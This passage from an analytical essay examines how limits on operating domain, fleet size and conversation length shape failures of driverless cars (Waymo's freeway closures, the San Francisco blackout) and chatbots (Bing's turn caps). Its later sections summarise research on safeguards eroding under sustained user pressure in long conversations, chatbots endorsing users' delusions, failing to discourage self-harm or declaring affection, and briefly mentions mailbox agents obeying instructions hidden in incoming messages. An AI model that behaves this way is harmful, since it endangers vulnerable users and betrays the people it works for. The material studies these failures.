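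A small, constant risk per mile would almost never produce seven incidents in one region on one day. A few closures probably confused one car after another. If so, the failure rate at those closures was high, and the overall rate was low only because the cars seldom encountered them, as in the example of the 1% context. The amount of use still mattered, since a larger fleet encounters a rare closure sooner.

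Breadth of use therefore explains the spring failures well. Years of freeway driving are weaker evidence than they sound, because "freeway" is too coarse a category. Most of those miles must have been on open road, while the ones that mattered were at closures with unusual signs or gaps between the cones. If specialists sat behind the wheel for much of the earlier driving, they would also have tended to take over before a car entered a closed lane. Their interventions could have warned Waymo of the fault, but only if someone worked out afterwards what the car would have done without them.

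This explanation is much weaker by the autumn, because Waymo already knew that freeway work zones were the problem, had recalled the cars over it, and had installed software written to address it. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If the cars drove about as far on freeways in both periods, the fix achieved very little. If they drove twice as far in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by about 60%, a real improvement that still left the problem unsolved. Without the mileage, or better still the number of closures the cars encountered, it is impossible to tell which is closer to the truth.

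"Incomplete repair" could mean two things. The June software may have left the original fault partly in place, or it may have handled the closures engineers had studied but failed at those with a different layout. The spring incidents suggest that the second is at least possible. In April the cars missed signs at closed ramps, and in May they drove between cones, so a fix for ramp signs alone would not have prevented the May failures. On the second reading, each new layout adds slightly to the kinds of use, and the repair is incomplete because engineers had not studied every layout.

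Even so, the DMV's account fits the November events better than Waymo's does. "More complex driving environments" fairly describes what Waymo faced in the spring, but it is a less convincing explanation for a kind of failure that the company had recalled nearly 4,000 cars to prevent.

Waymo's countermeasures lower different terms of the weighted sum. Better recognition of work zones lowers the failure rate p in that context. Routing cars away from planned closures lowers the share w, and the November 6 update seems to have been meant to do the same, since its stated purpose was to reduce exposure. How well this works depends on how well the company knows where the closures are, and three cars entered closed lanes three days after that update.

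The ban sets the share to zero, which is the only measure certain to prevent these failures. While it lasts, though, Waymo's driverless rides will produce no evidence about whether p has fallen, so that evidence has to come from simulation, closed courses and the cars with specialists on board. California's condition for lifting the ban is sensibly about p, so Waymo cannot meet it by driving more miles on city streets. Sataua reports that the company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

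### Twice the riders or a second city

Suppose a driverless taxi service gave 10 million rides in its first year, all in one city, and will give 20 million in its second year. It could give them all in the same city, or split them equally between that city and another where it has so far given only 1,000 test rides. Which plan should reveal more new faults?

The answer depends on how many faults the two cities share. Assume again that each tenfold increase in rides reveals about the same number of new faults, here 20 that both cities share and 2 specific to each city. Assume also that the shared faults cause failures equally often in both cities.

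The number of rides that can reveal shared faults grows from 10 million to 30 million under either plan. This threefold increase is 0.48 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so it reveals about 9.5 shared faults. The number of rides that can reveal faults specific to the second city grows from 1,000 to about 10 million. This is four tenfold steps, so it reveals 8 of those faults.

| New faults expected in the second year | All rides in the first city | Rides split between two cities |
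| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by both cities | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Peculiar to the first city | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Peculiar to the second city | 0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 10.5 | 18.1 |

The second city reveals about 70% more new faults, although only one fault in 11 is specific to either city. Rides in the first city have already revealed its frequent faults, while nearly all of the second city's remain. A fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 rides will also do much more damage before engineers repair it than one that causes a failure once in 20 million.

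If neither city had faults of its own, the two plans would reveal the same number. Doubling in one city would reveal more only if the second city were much easier. If the shared faults caused failures there only half as often, and the city had a tenth as many faults of its own, the split would reveal about 9.4 new faults and doubling 10.5. A company that moves from a rainy city with old, narrow streets to a dry one with wide streets might be in this position. It would be wrong to take a first year with few failures in the new city as proof that its cars can go anywhere.

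The calculation also leaves out any breadth that doubling the rides in one city may add. New riders may travel at hours or to districts that the first ones avoided. Some faults also appear only when many driverless cars are close together, such as fifty on one street, and a single car would not reveal them by driving more miles. If such faults are common, growth within one city can reveal problems that would stay hidden if the same cars were spread over two cities.

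The table counts the faults that cause at least one failure, whether or not anyone notices those failures. In a city where nobody is looking for failures, the eight extra faults might cause them for months before anyone found out.

For a chatbot, the equivalent choice is between doubling the number of people who ask it to draft emails and letting half of a larger group connect it to their mailboxes. The assumption that the two uses share most faults is much harder to defend in this case. When a chatbot only drafts emails, the user decides whether to send a bad one, but a chatbot with access to the mailbox can send it, delete the original or follow instructions hidden in a stranger's message. Most of the faults that matter with mailbox access may occur only with that access, in which case even a very large number of drafted emails would reveal few of them.

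## Limits on where and how driverless cars operate

When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, it narrows their operational design domain, the conditions it designed them for. The term comes from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. Its definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, allows for limits on area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day.

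Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples of such limits. One system drives only on freeways with clear markings and no construction, in slow traffic and fair weather. Another stays inside a set area and drives only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

A company can enforce some of these limits without relying on the car's judgment. The route planner can leave out every freeway ramp and every street beyond the boundary, the software can cap the speed, and the booking system can stop taking rides at dusk. Limits on weather and construction are harder to enforce. Forecasts and lists of planned closures help, but fog can settle on one hill and a road crew can start early, so the car often has to detect that it is leaving its domain. A rule against driving through construction zones works only if the car can recognise them, and Waymo's cars could not do so at some freeway closures in 2026.

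California's rules have the same problem. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars are designed to be unable to drive themselves outside the domain it has declared. The manufacturer must also list the conditions its cars can't handle reliably and explain how they detect and respond to bad weather. If rain is outside the declared domain and a car fails to detect it, the car will keep driving itself despite the certification.

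### What a car does at the edge

The SAE standard sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5, partly by who has to act when the system reaches its limits. According to iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a Level 3 car prompts a person on board to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi limited to certain operating conditions, has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. This is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

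The standard allows the car to pull off the road, return to a depot, or stop in its lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pressing SAE to set a minimum standard for such stops. He adds that a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in moving traffic to wait for remote help when a human driver would not.

Moving can be worse than stopping, though. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2023 crash in which a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. It should have stayed where it was, but doing so would be wrong on a road that an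 ambulance needed, so no fixed rule about stopping is safe everywhere.

### What each kind of limit reduces

Keeping driverless cars out of certain situations, such as freeway driving, prevents the failures that would have happened there but does not affect failures elsewhere.

A fleet cap reduces the number of miles driven but doesn't change the failure rate per mile. If a company cuts its fleet from 1,000 cars to 500, it can expect half as many failures a day while its engineers look for the fault. A cap also limits how many cars can fail at the same time in one city.

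Cruise's fleet was under a cap of this sort when the dragging happened. In August 2023 its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. According to the Assembly committee's paper, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The cut made it less likely that a Cruise car would be passing when somebody knocked a pedestrian into the road, but it could not change how the car would respond.

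A limit on autonomy puts a human driver in the car to correct the system's errors. The failure rate on the road is then

failure rate = rate of system errors × share of errors the driver misses

If the system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of them, the car fails once in a million miles. If engineers improve the system so that it errs a tenth as often, but the driver, who now rarely has to do anything, starts to daydream and misses 10% of the errors, the car still fails once in a million miles. The share of errors the driver misses depends on how often the system makes them, so a system that seldom errs may be harder to supervise than one that errs every day.

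### Waymo's narrow service and Tesla's wide one

Waymo runs cars without a driver in tightly limited situations, while Tesla has mostly done the opposite. Tesla sells private owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which they can use on most roads as long as they watch the road and stay ready to take over. Tesla told shareholders in January 2026 that the system had nearly 1.1 million paying customers, about 245 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet. The system is Level 2 under the SAE standard, which assigns levels by the role a person is supposed to play, so the person in the driver's seat is still the driver even if they neglect to watch the road.

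Tesla's customers use its software in far more kinds of places than Waymo's cars go, which should help Tesla discover faults. But the miles those customers drive are much weaker evidence of how safely the software would drive alone, because drivers step in before many errors become failures. Waymo's specialists do the same in its test cars.

Tesla limits the situations in which its cars operate without a driver. It opened a small robotaxi service in part of Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides there with no employee on board. Elsewhere it kept a person at the wheel. After a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left many Waymo cars stuck, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that Tesla's robotaxis "were unaffected". Smart Cities Dive (2025) points out that Tesla's cars in the city had human drivers. Because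 those drivers were present, the cars' success that night is very little evidence of whether Tesla's software could have managed alone.

### How regulators write limits into permits

California has the most detailed rules in the United States. Under the rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. It must complete 50,000 miles at each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

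Driving 50,000 miles without a failure is a very weak statistical test. By the rule of three, it rules out only failure rates above about one in 16,700 miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated a minimum of 3.9 million miles for injuries. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California covered 50,000 miles in a little over three hours on average.

The rules require a company to drive these miles throughout its intended domain, which spreads them thinly. If engineers divide each of the five conditions (area, road, speed, weather and time of day) into only four categories, there are 1,024 combinations. If all were possible, 50,000 miles would average about 49 miles for each. The mileage requirement can expose a plainly incompetent car. Beyond that, the state relies on the company's "safety case", a structured argument with supporting evidence that the DMV may show to outside experts.

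Under the DMV's order, a company with a permit needs new approval before it expands its domain to new types of road, new areas, or different hours or days. It also needs approval to add new vehicle models, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, or remove a restriction it had declared. For ordinary cars, each application requires another 25,000 miles of testing. A company does not have to apply to increase the number of cars, even if it puts ten times as many in a district it already serves.

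The 2026 rules let the DMV later cut a company's fleet, shrink its operating domain, shorten its hours or require a human in the car again. The DMV can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", the term used in the freeway order of November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

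That order was fairly restrained. The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes covered its whole fleet and had no finished remedy, so the DMV could apparently have taken every Waymo car in California off the road. Under the old rules, its only choices would have been to do that or to bargain, as it did with Cruise.

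The federal government caps the number of vehicles a company may deploy under an exemption from safety standards. Those standards assume that a car has a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors, so a company that wants to leave them out needs an exemption. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes it as the first of its kind for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years and must tell the agency about crashes and inappropriate stops (Carrier Management, 2026). The exemption runs until July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

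Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles at the time, so the cap lets the fleet grow almost 50-fold. The cap does not apply to Waymo, whose cars have steering wheels and already number far more than 2,500. In its decision, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver. The number of driverless cars a company may run under federal law therefore depends on whether they have manual controls such as pedals, not on how well they drive.

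The European Union's initial cap did apply to the driving system. Its 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles allowed type approval (the certificate a model needs before a manufacturer can sell it) only for small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission said in 2025 that it planned to loosen these limits. A cap per type is crude because it doesn't control where the cars operate. A manufacturer could put all 1,500 in one city or spread them across a continent, and the risk of a mass breakdown would be very different.

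### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began shortly after 1 pm and peaked about two hours later, when it affected around 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

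Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as human drivers should, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. This worked for the first few hours of the outage. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 that problems began as the outage continued into the evening. As more cars reached dark signals, they sent more requests, and the assistants fell behind. Cars waited at intersections for answers, and traffic built up around them. Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants worked from Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

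Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions, or about twice for each car in the area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative had described these incidents with emergency services to a state regulator in January as a "small number of instances". The description is accurate, but it gives little indication of the harm that a 40-minute delay can do.

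The city had trouble reaching Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted Waymo's leadership himself. Waymo had let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations, and the electricity company had underestimated how long the outage would last. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed rides the next day.

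In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo stressed that its cars had successfully passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is less impressive given the 1,593 long stops. If most of the stops were at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five signals that the cars passed.

According to the same account, Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was adapting them to its current scale.

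### How the larger fleet created the failure

Most of the failures described so far would eventually have happened to a single car that drove far enough, but this one would not have. A lone Waymo car in the same blackout would have requested confirmation, received it within seconds and driven on.

An invented example shows how quickly the trouble grows. Suppose that 70 assistants take a minute to answer each request, and that in a blackout each car needs help after every eight minutes of driving. The assistants can then answer 70 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 560 cars moving. Ignoring random variation, the fleet settles into this pattern:

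| Cars in the blackout | Moving | Getting an answer | Waiting in the queue | Time in the queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 356 | 44 | 0 | none |
| 800 | 560 | 70 | 170 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,600 | 560 | 70 | 970 | 13.9 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 400 to 800 raises the number of stopped cars from 44 to 240, and doubling it again raises the number to 1,040. Above 630 cars, each car the company adds lengthens the queue without increasing the moving traffic. The example also leaves out stopped cars blocking others. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants might have needed to free them in a particular order. He suspected that poor systems for sorting requests could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

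Nobody would see this backlog coming in ordinary conditions. By Hubbard's count, stops for remote help in California averaged about 1.2 a minute in the third quarter of 2026, which 70 people can easily handle. Waymo also says that its approach had worked in smaller outages. That was true, but it was misleading evidence about larger ones, because a queue that stays empty at 60 requests a minute can keep growing at 80.

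The formula np assumes that p stays the same as n grows. In the blackout, the chance that a car would get stuck depended on how many others were requesting help. A small fleet could not have revealed this fault, however long it operated. In the invented example, 400 cars could drive through a hundred blackouts without a queue for help.

Cars that share support staff can fail together, just as cars that share software can. Suppose each of 800 cars independently spent 1% of its time stuck. About eight would be stuck at any moment, and there would almost never be more than 20. If instead all 800 got stuck together 1% of the time, the average would still be eight, but the whole fleet would occasionally block the streets at once. A city can work around eight stranded cars much more easily than 800. Human drivers also cause plenty of trouble at intersections where the traffic lights are out, but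 they don't all depend on the same 70 support staff.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right in the sense that the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. But the rule that made them send requests to staff was in the software, and whether it caused harm depended on the number of cars and staff, so the fault lay in the combination of the rule and those numbers.

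The confirmation check was a sensible precaution when Waymo had few cars, because a wrong guess at a dark intersection can kill someone and a short wait does little harm. As the fleet grew, the benefit of each check stayed about the same or shrank as the software improved, while the harm from many cars checking at once rose steeply. The precaution could become a fault without anyone making a bad decision, because Waymo kept the rule after the fleet had grown too large for it.

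Waymo's remedy was to relax the human check at dark signals. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Jain as saying that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This removes the queue for assistance, but any error the assistants used to catch at a dark signal will now go uncorrected. That is probably a good trade with 800 cars in a blackout, though the cars need to be better at judging dark intersections than they were when Waymo first added the check.

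The remedy also applies only to power cuts, but holiday crowds and closed streets can overwhelm a fleet even when every traffic light is working. On July 4, 2026, stalled Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. Lurie then asked the state for tougher standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

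### Should large fleets need another permit?

After the blackout, Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise NHTSA, proposed requiring robotaxi companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, and to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman called the blackout a warning and said an earthquake would have been a much more serious problem. Cummings also wanted federal rules on remote operations, with backup staff for a catastrophe. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, which reported their proposal, includes no reply to it from Waymo or any other company.

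Waymo might respond with its general case for growth. At the March hearing, its representative began with the company's crash record in San Francisco, and if driverless miles replace more dangerous human ones, a delay in adding cars would mean more injuries. But the proposal does not require a permanent cap. The review would give companies a reason to plan for a mass breakdown, and those that had already done so could presumably pass it quickly.

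The choice of threshold matters more. Waymo had over 2,500 cars nationwide in December 2025, but the blackout involved only about 800 of them. A better threshold would be based on the ratio of cars that a single event could stop to people available to free them. Outsiders can't currently calculate this, because Waymo declined to tell the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars. It also declined to tell them how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

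So far, California has regulated how companies respond to emergencies but has not limited the size of their fleets. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, a company has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave or avoid it. Most of these requirements come from a law the state passed in 2024, before the blackout. The 30-second rule would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. The two-minute rule is less reassuring because it only covers sending the instruction, and a car boxed in at a dark intersection may be unable to leave.

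The new reporting rules may also leave most of a similar event unreported. Companies must report each "immobilization" and whether several of their cars were immobilized at once. But the Assembly committee's paper defines the term as covering only a car that someone has to retrieve or that a human has to drive, on the spot or remotely. So it doesn't seem to cover a car that sits in traffic for 20 minutes until a remote assistant advises it. In San Francisco, the definition would clearly cover the roughly 63 retrievals, about 4% of the 1,593 long stops.

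Two months before the blackout, Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, had suggested that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, so that officials could learn whether a company could cope before a real emergency happened. These exercises could help reveal failures that depend on scale, because a company can simulate a blackout with 10,000 cars before it owns that many.

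## Limits on conversation length, users and functions in chatbots

A chatbot's developer can limit how long conversations last, who takes part in them and what the software may do, much as a driverless car's operator can limit which streets it uses. Microsoft limited conversation length in February 2023, a week and a half after releasing a chatbot that failed conspicuously in long conversations.

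### Bing's five-turn cap

Microsoft added the chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and let a selected group of people try it first. These testers were in more than 169 countries, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that they could chat for as long as they liked. So Microsoft limited who could use the chatbot but hardly limited the subject or length of conversations.

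Strange conversations soon appeared online. In one, described in Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*, Bing refused to list showings of *Avatar: The Way of Water*, saying it was still 2022 and the film wasn't out. When the user objected, it called them "unreasonable and stubborn". *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such cases, includes a conversation in which a New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires, and the chatbot declared its love for him and wrote, "You're married, but you love me."

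Microsoft found that the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions, and gave two explanations. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought the second problem required so much prompting that most people would never see it. It also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and a few sessions had lasted two hours.

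On February 17, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, each a question and a reply, and allowed 50 turns a day. The software cleared the conversation history at the end of each session. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The 1% figure makes the cap look less intrusive than it was. If the other 99% of conversations averaged six messages, the longest 1% would still contain at least 8% of all messages. The cap also took effect after about ten messages, so it cut short everything between ten and 50 as well. Users complained loudly, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and Microsoft began raising the caps within a week:

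| Date (2023) | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Between March and June | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Meanwhile, engineers worked on both problems. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions. Microsoft introduced tags to track who had written what. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, said the tags were needed before a new set of hidden instructions could be introduced, and that those instructions had to be in place before the turn limit could go up (Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*). On tone, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced a setting that let users choose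 between precise and creative replies. Microsoft also added a turn counter and loosened some unnecessary constraints on replies.

In October 2023 Parakhin answered requests for 40 or 50 turns by saying nobody reached 30, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). That can't have been literally true, since some users wanted more turns for research papers. Microsoft lifted the daily cap on the free version, by then called Copilot, in January 2024 (MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024)). In April, it removed both limits for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365.

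Microsoft used the limited rollout fairly well. It set the cap well below the length at which the trouble had appeared, repaired a specific defect and then raised the cap in steps. But Microsoft could not tell from five-turn conversations whether the repair worked at turn 15. When it raised the cap to ten turns, an executive quoted by Digital Trends cited "steady progress with quality of experience", which is much vaguer than a failure rate.

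The cap also did not prevent mistakes that can happen without a long conversation. For example, Bing could get the year wrong in its first reply, and a five-turn limit would only have shortened the argument that followed.

### Why a long history can raise the failure rate

A long conversation contains more replies, so it has more chances to go wrong even if length has no other effect. If each reply fails with probability 1 in 1,000, a conversation with five replies has a 0.5% chance of at least one failure, and one with 100 replies has a 9.5% chance. A cap on length doesn't prevent these failures if users continue in a new conversation. It helps more if the failure rate per reply rises with length, which might happen for several reasons.

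The developer's instructions come at the start of a conversation and make up a shrinking share of the text as it grows. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compute how much each earlier token should influence the next one. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token instruction would get half of it when the text was 400 tokens long, but only 1% at 20,000 tokens.

The influence of an opening also fades in real models, which don't spread attention evenly. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small open models pairs of texts that began differently and continued identically, then compared the models' internal states. Each time the continuation grew tenfold, the difference between the states shrank to between 20% and 28% of its previous size. The measurements stopped at about 2,000 tokens, and the continuations were encyclopedia passages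 unrelated to the openings. A model might attend much more to an opening instruction once a user's request makes it relevant.

Training on longer conversations can reduce this effect. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on making models follow instructions at adjustable strengths, trained one version of a model only on single replies. It trained another with one to four unrelated earlier turns added before half of the requests. The first version's score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn, while the second's stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from training on short examples.

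Another reason is that the model's own replies, including any mistakes, become part of its input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this with 627 tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarising. They gave five models each task either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower when the task came in pieces. When the researchers replayed the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

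That recovers only about a seventh of the average loss, so the models' own replies were a fairly small part of the problem. The effect varied widely, however. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies fixed 51% of the failed conversations but caused 15% of the successful ones to fail. Results improved on choosing which software functions to call but worsened on coding, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found a similar partial recovery on mathematics problems. Deleting a chatbot's past replies is therefore a poor general remedy, and so is a cap that makes users start again halfway through a programming job.

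The number of possible conversations also grows exponentially with length. Even if each message could take only two forms, a conversation of 11 messages could go 2,048 ways, and one of 101 messages about 2.5 × 10³⁰ ways. In this simplified case, testers can try every short conversation but practically none of the long ones. They will almost certainly miss a fault that needs a particular sequence of 30 messages, though a billion users may still produce that sequence.

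### What happens to safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but then give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

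Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured a decline of this kind in three open models. They gave each model a harmful request and had a second copy of the same model play a user who kept pressing for an answer. One request concerned specialised medical advice and the other weapons. A separate program classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of safe replies:

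| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began at around the second reply, and most of it had happened by the sixth. A five-turn cap like Bing's would therefore have come too late to prevent much of it. A determined user can also start a new conversation and try again. Bing's caps allowed ten conversations a day. If each first reply had a 10% chance of being unsafe, as GPT-OSS-20B's did on the medical request, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one unsafe reply.

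Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline, because the simulated user also applied more pressure in longer conversations. They used only two requests and one automatic judge, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary users.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. They took 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, and had newer models reply to each user message. Another model judged the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or failing to discourage self-harm.

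The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The model was replying to the same messages in both cases, so this is better evidence about the effect of conversation history than a comparison between early and late messages. It still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the extra messages came from troubled conversations and contained an older chatbot's replies, which GPT-5.4 might never have written.

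Moore and colleagues partly allowed for this by adjusting for how often the same behaviour had already appeared in the conversation. Each extra 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and professions of affection or a special bond by about 6. Extra messages had no clear effect on flattery or active help with harm, so a long history seems to affect some safeguards much more than others.

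### Ordinary tasks, and evidence that length can be harmless

Long conversations can also cause failures unrelated to safety. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models 542 coding tasks and changed the requirements over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. A user who checked the program only after the first turn would not have seen these failures.

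*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. Accuracy and the ability to withhold an answer when the suggestions were wrong fell by up to 30% on average. After first declining to answer, some models accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones.

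These experiments change both how information reaches the model and how long the conversation is. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, separated the two more carefully. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or after up to 20 turns of other conversation. The extra turns mostly made no difference or improved accuracy. But Qwen2.5 became less accurate, and answered "I don't know" less often, as the number of misleading turns increased.

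That result suggests that the content of earlier messages matters more than the length of the conversation, though a long conversation leaves more room for misleading claims, abandoned requirements and pressure. *Drift No More?* (2025) presents a model in which drift settles at a stable level, and disputes that behaviour must keep getting worse. The figures from Salmani and Lewis partly fit this model, since the decline slowed after the first few replies but had not stopped by the 51st.

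### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer OpenAI models do better in long, troubled conversations. In Moore and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in about 50% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 16%. The share of replies that discouraged self-harm rose from 30% to 70%. Progress was uneven, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, showed delusion-related behaviour in only 32% of replies.

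Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed a delusion in 12% of replies to the relevant conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32% and Grok 4.20 in 62%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. The researchers chose conversations in which an earlier chatbot had behaved badly, so these are not rates for everyday use. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found similar differences between models when they tested them at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better, according to 404 Media.

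OpenAI's tests also show improvement. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported in May that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or measured something else. Without the starting rates, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

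On ordinary tasks the gap is smaller but still substantial. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o lost 0.19 points when a task came in pieces, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.14. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) used the same kind of test and found that GPT-5.2 dropped from 92.7% to 48.5%.

Newer models tend to start with a lower failure rate, but a long message history can still raise it. In 20-message stretches, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm far less often than GPT-4o, but its failure rate rose by more than a third when it received 350 more messages.

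### What a cap on length removes

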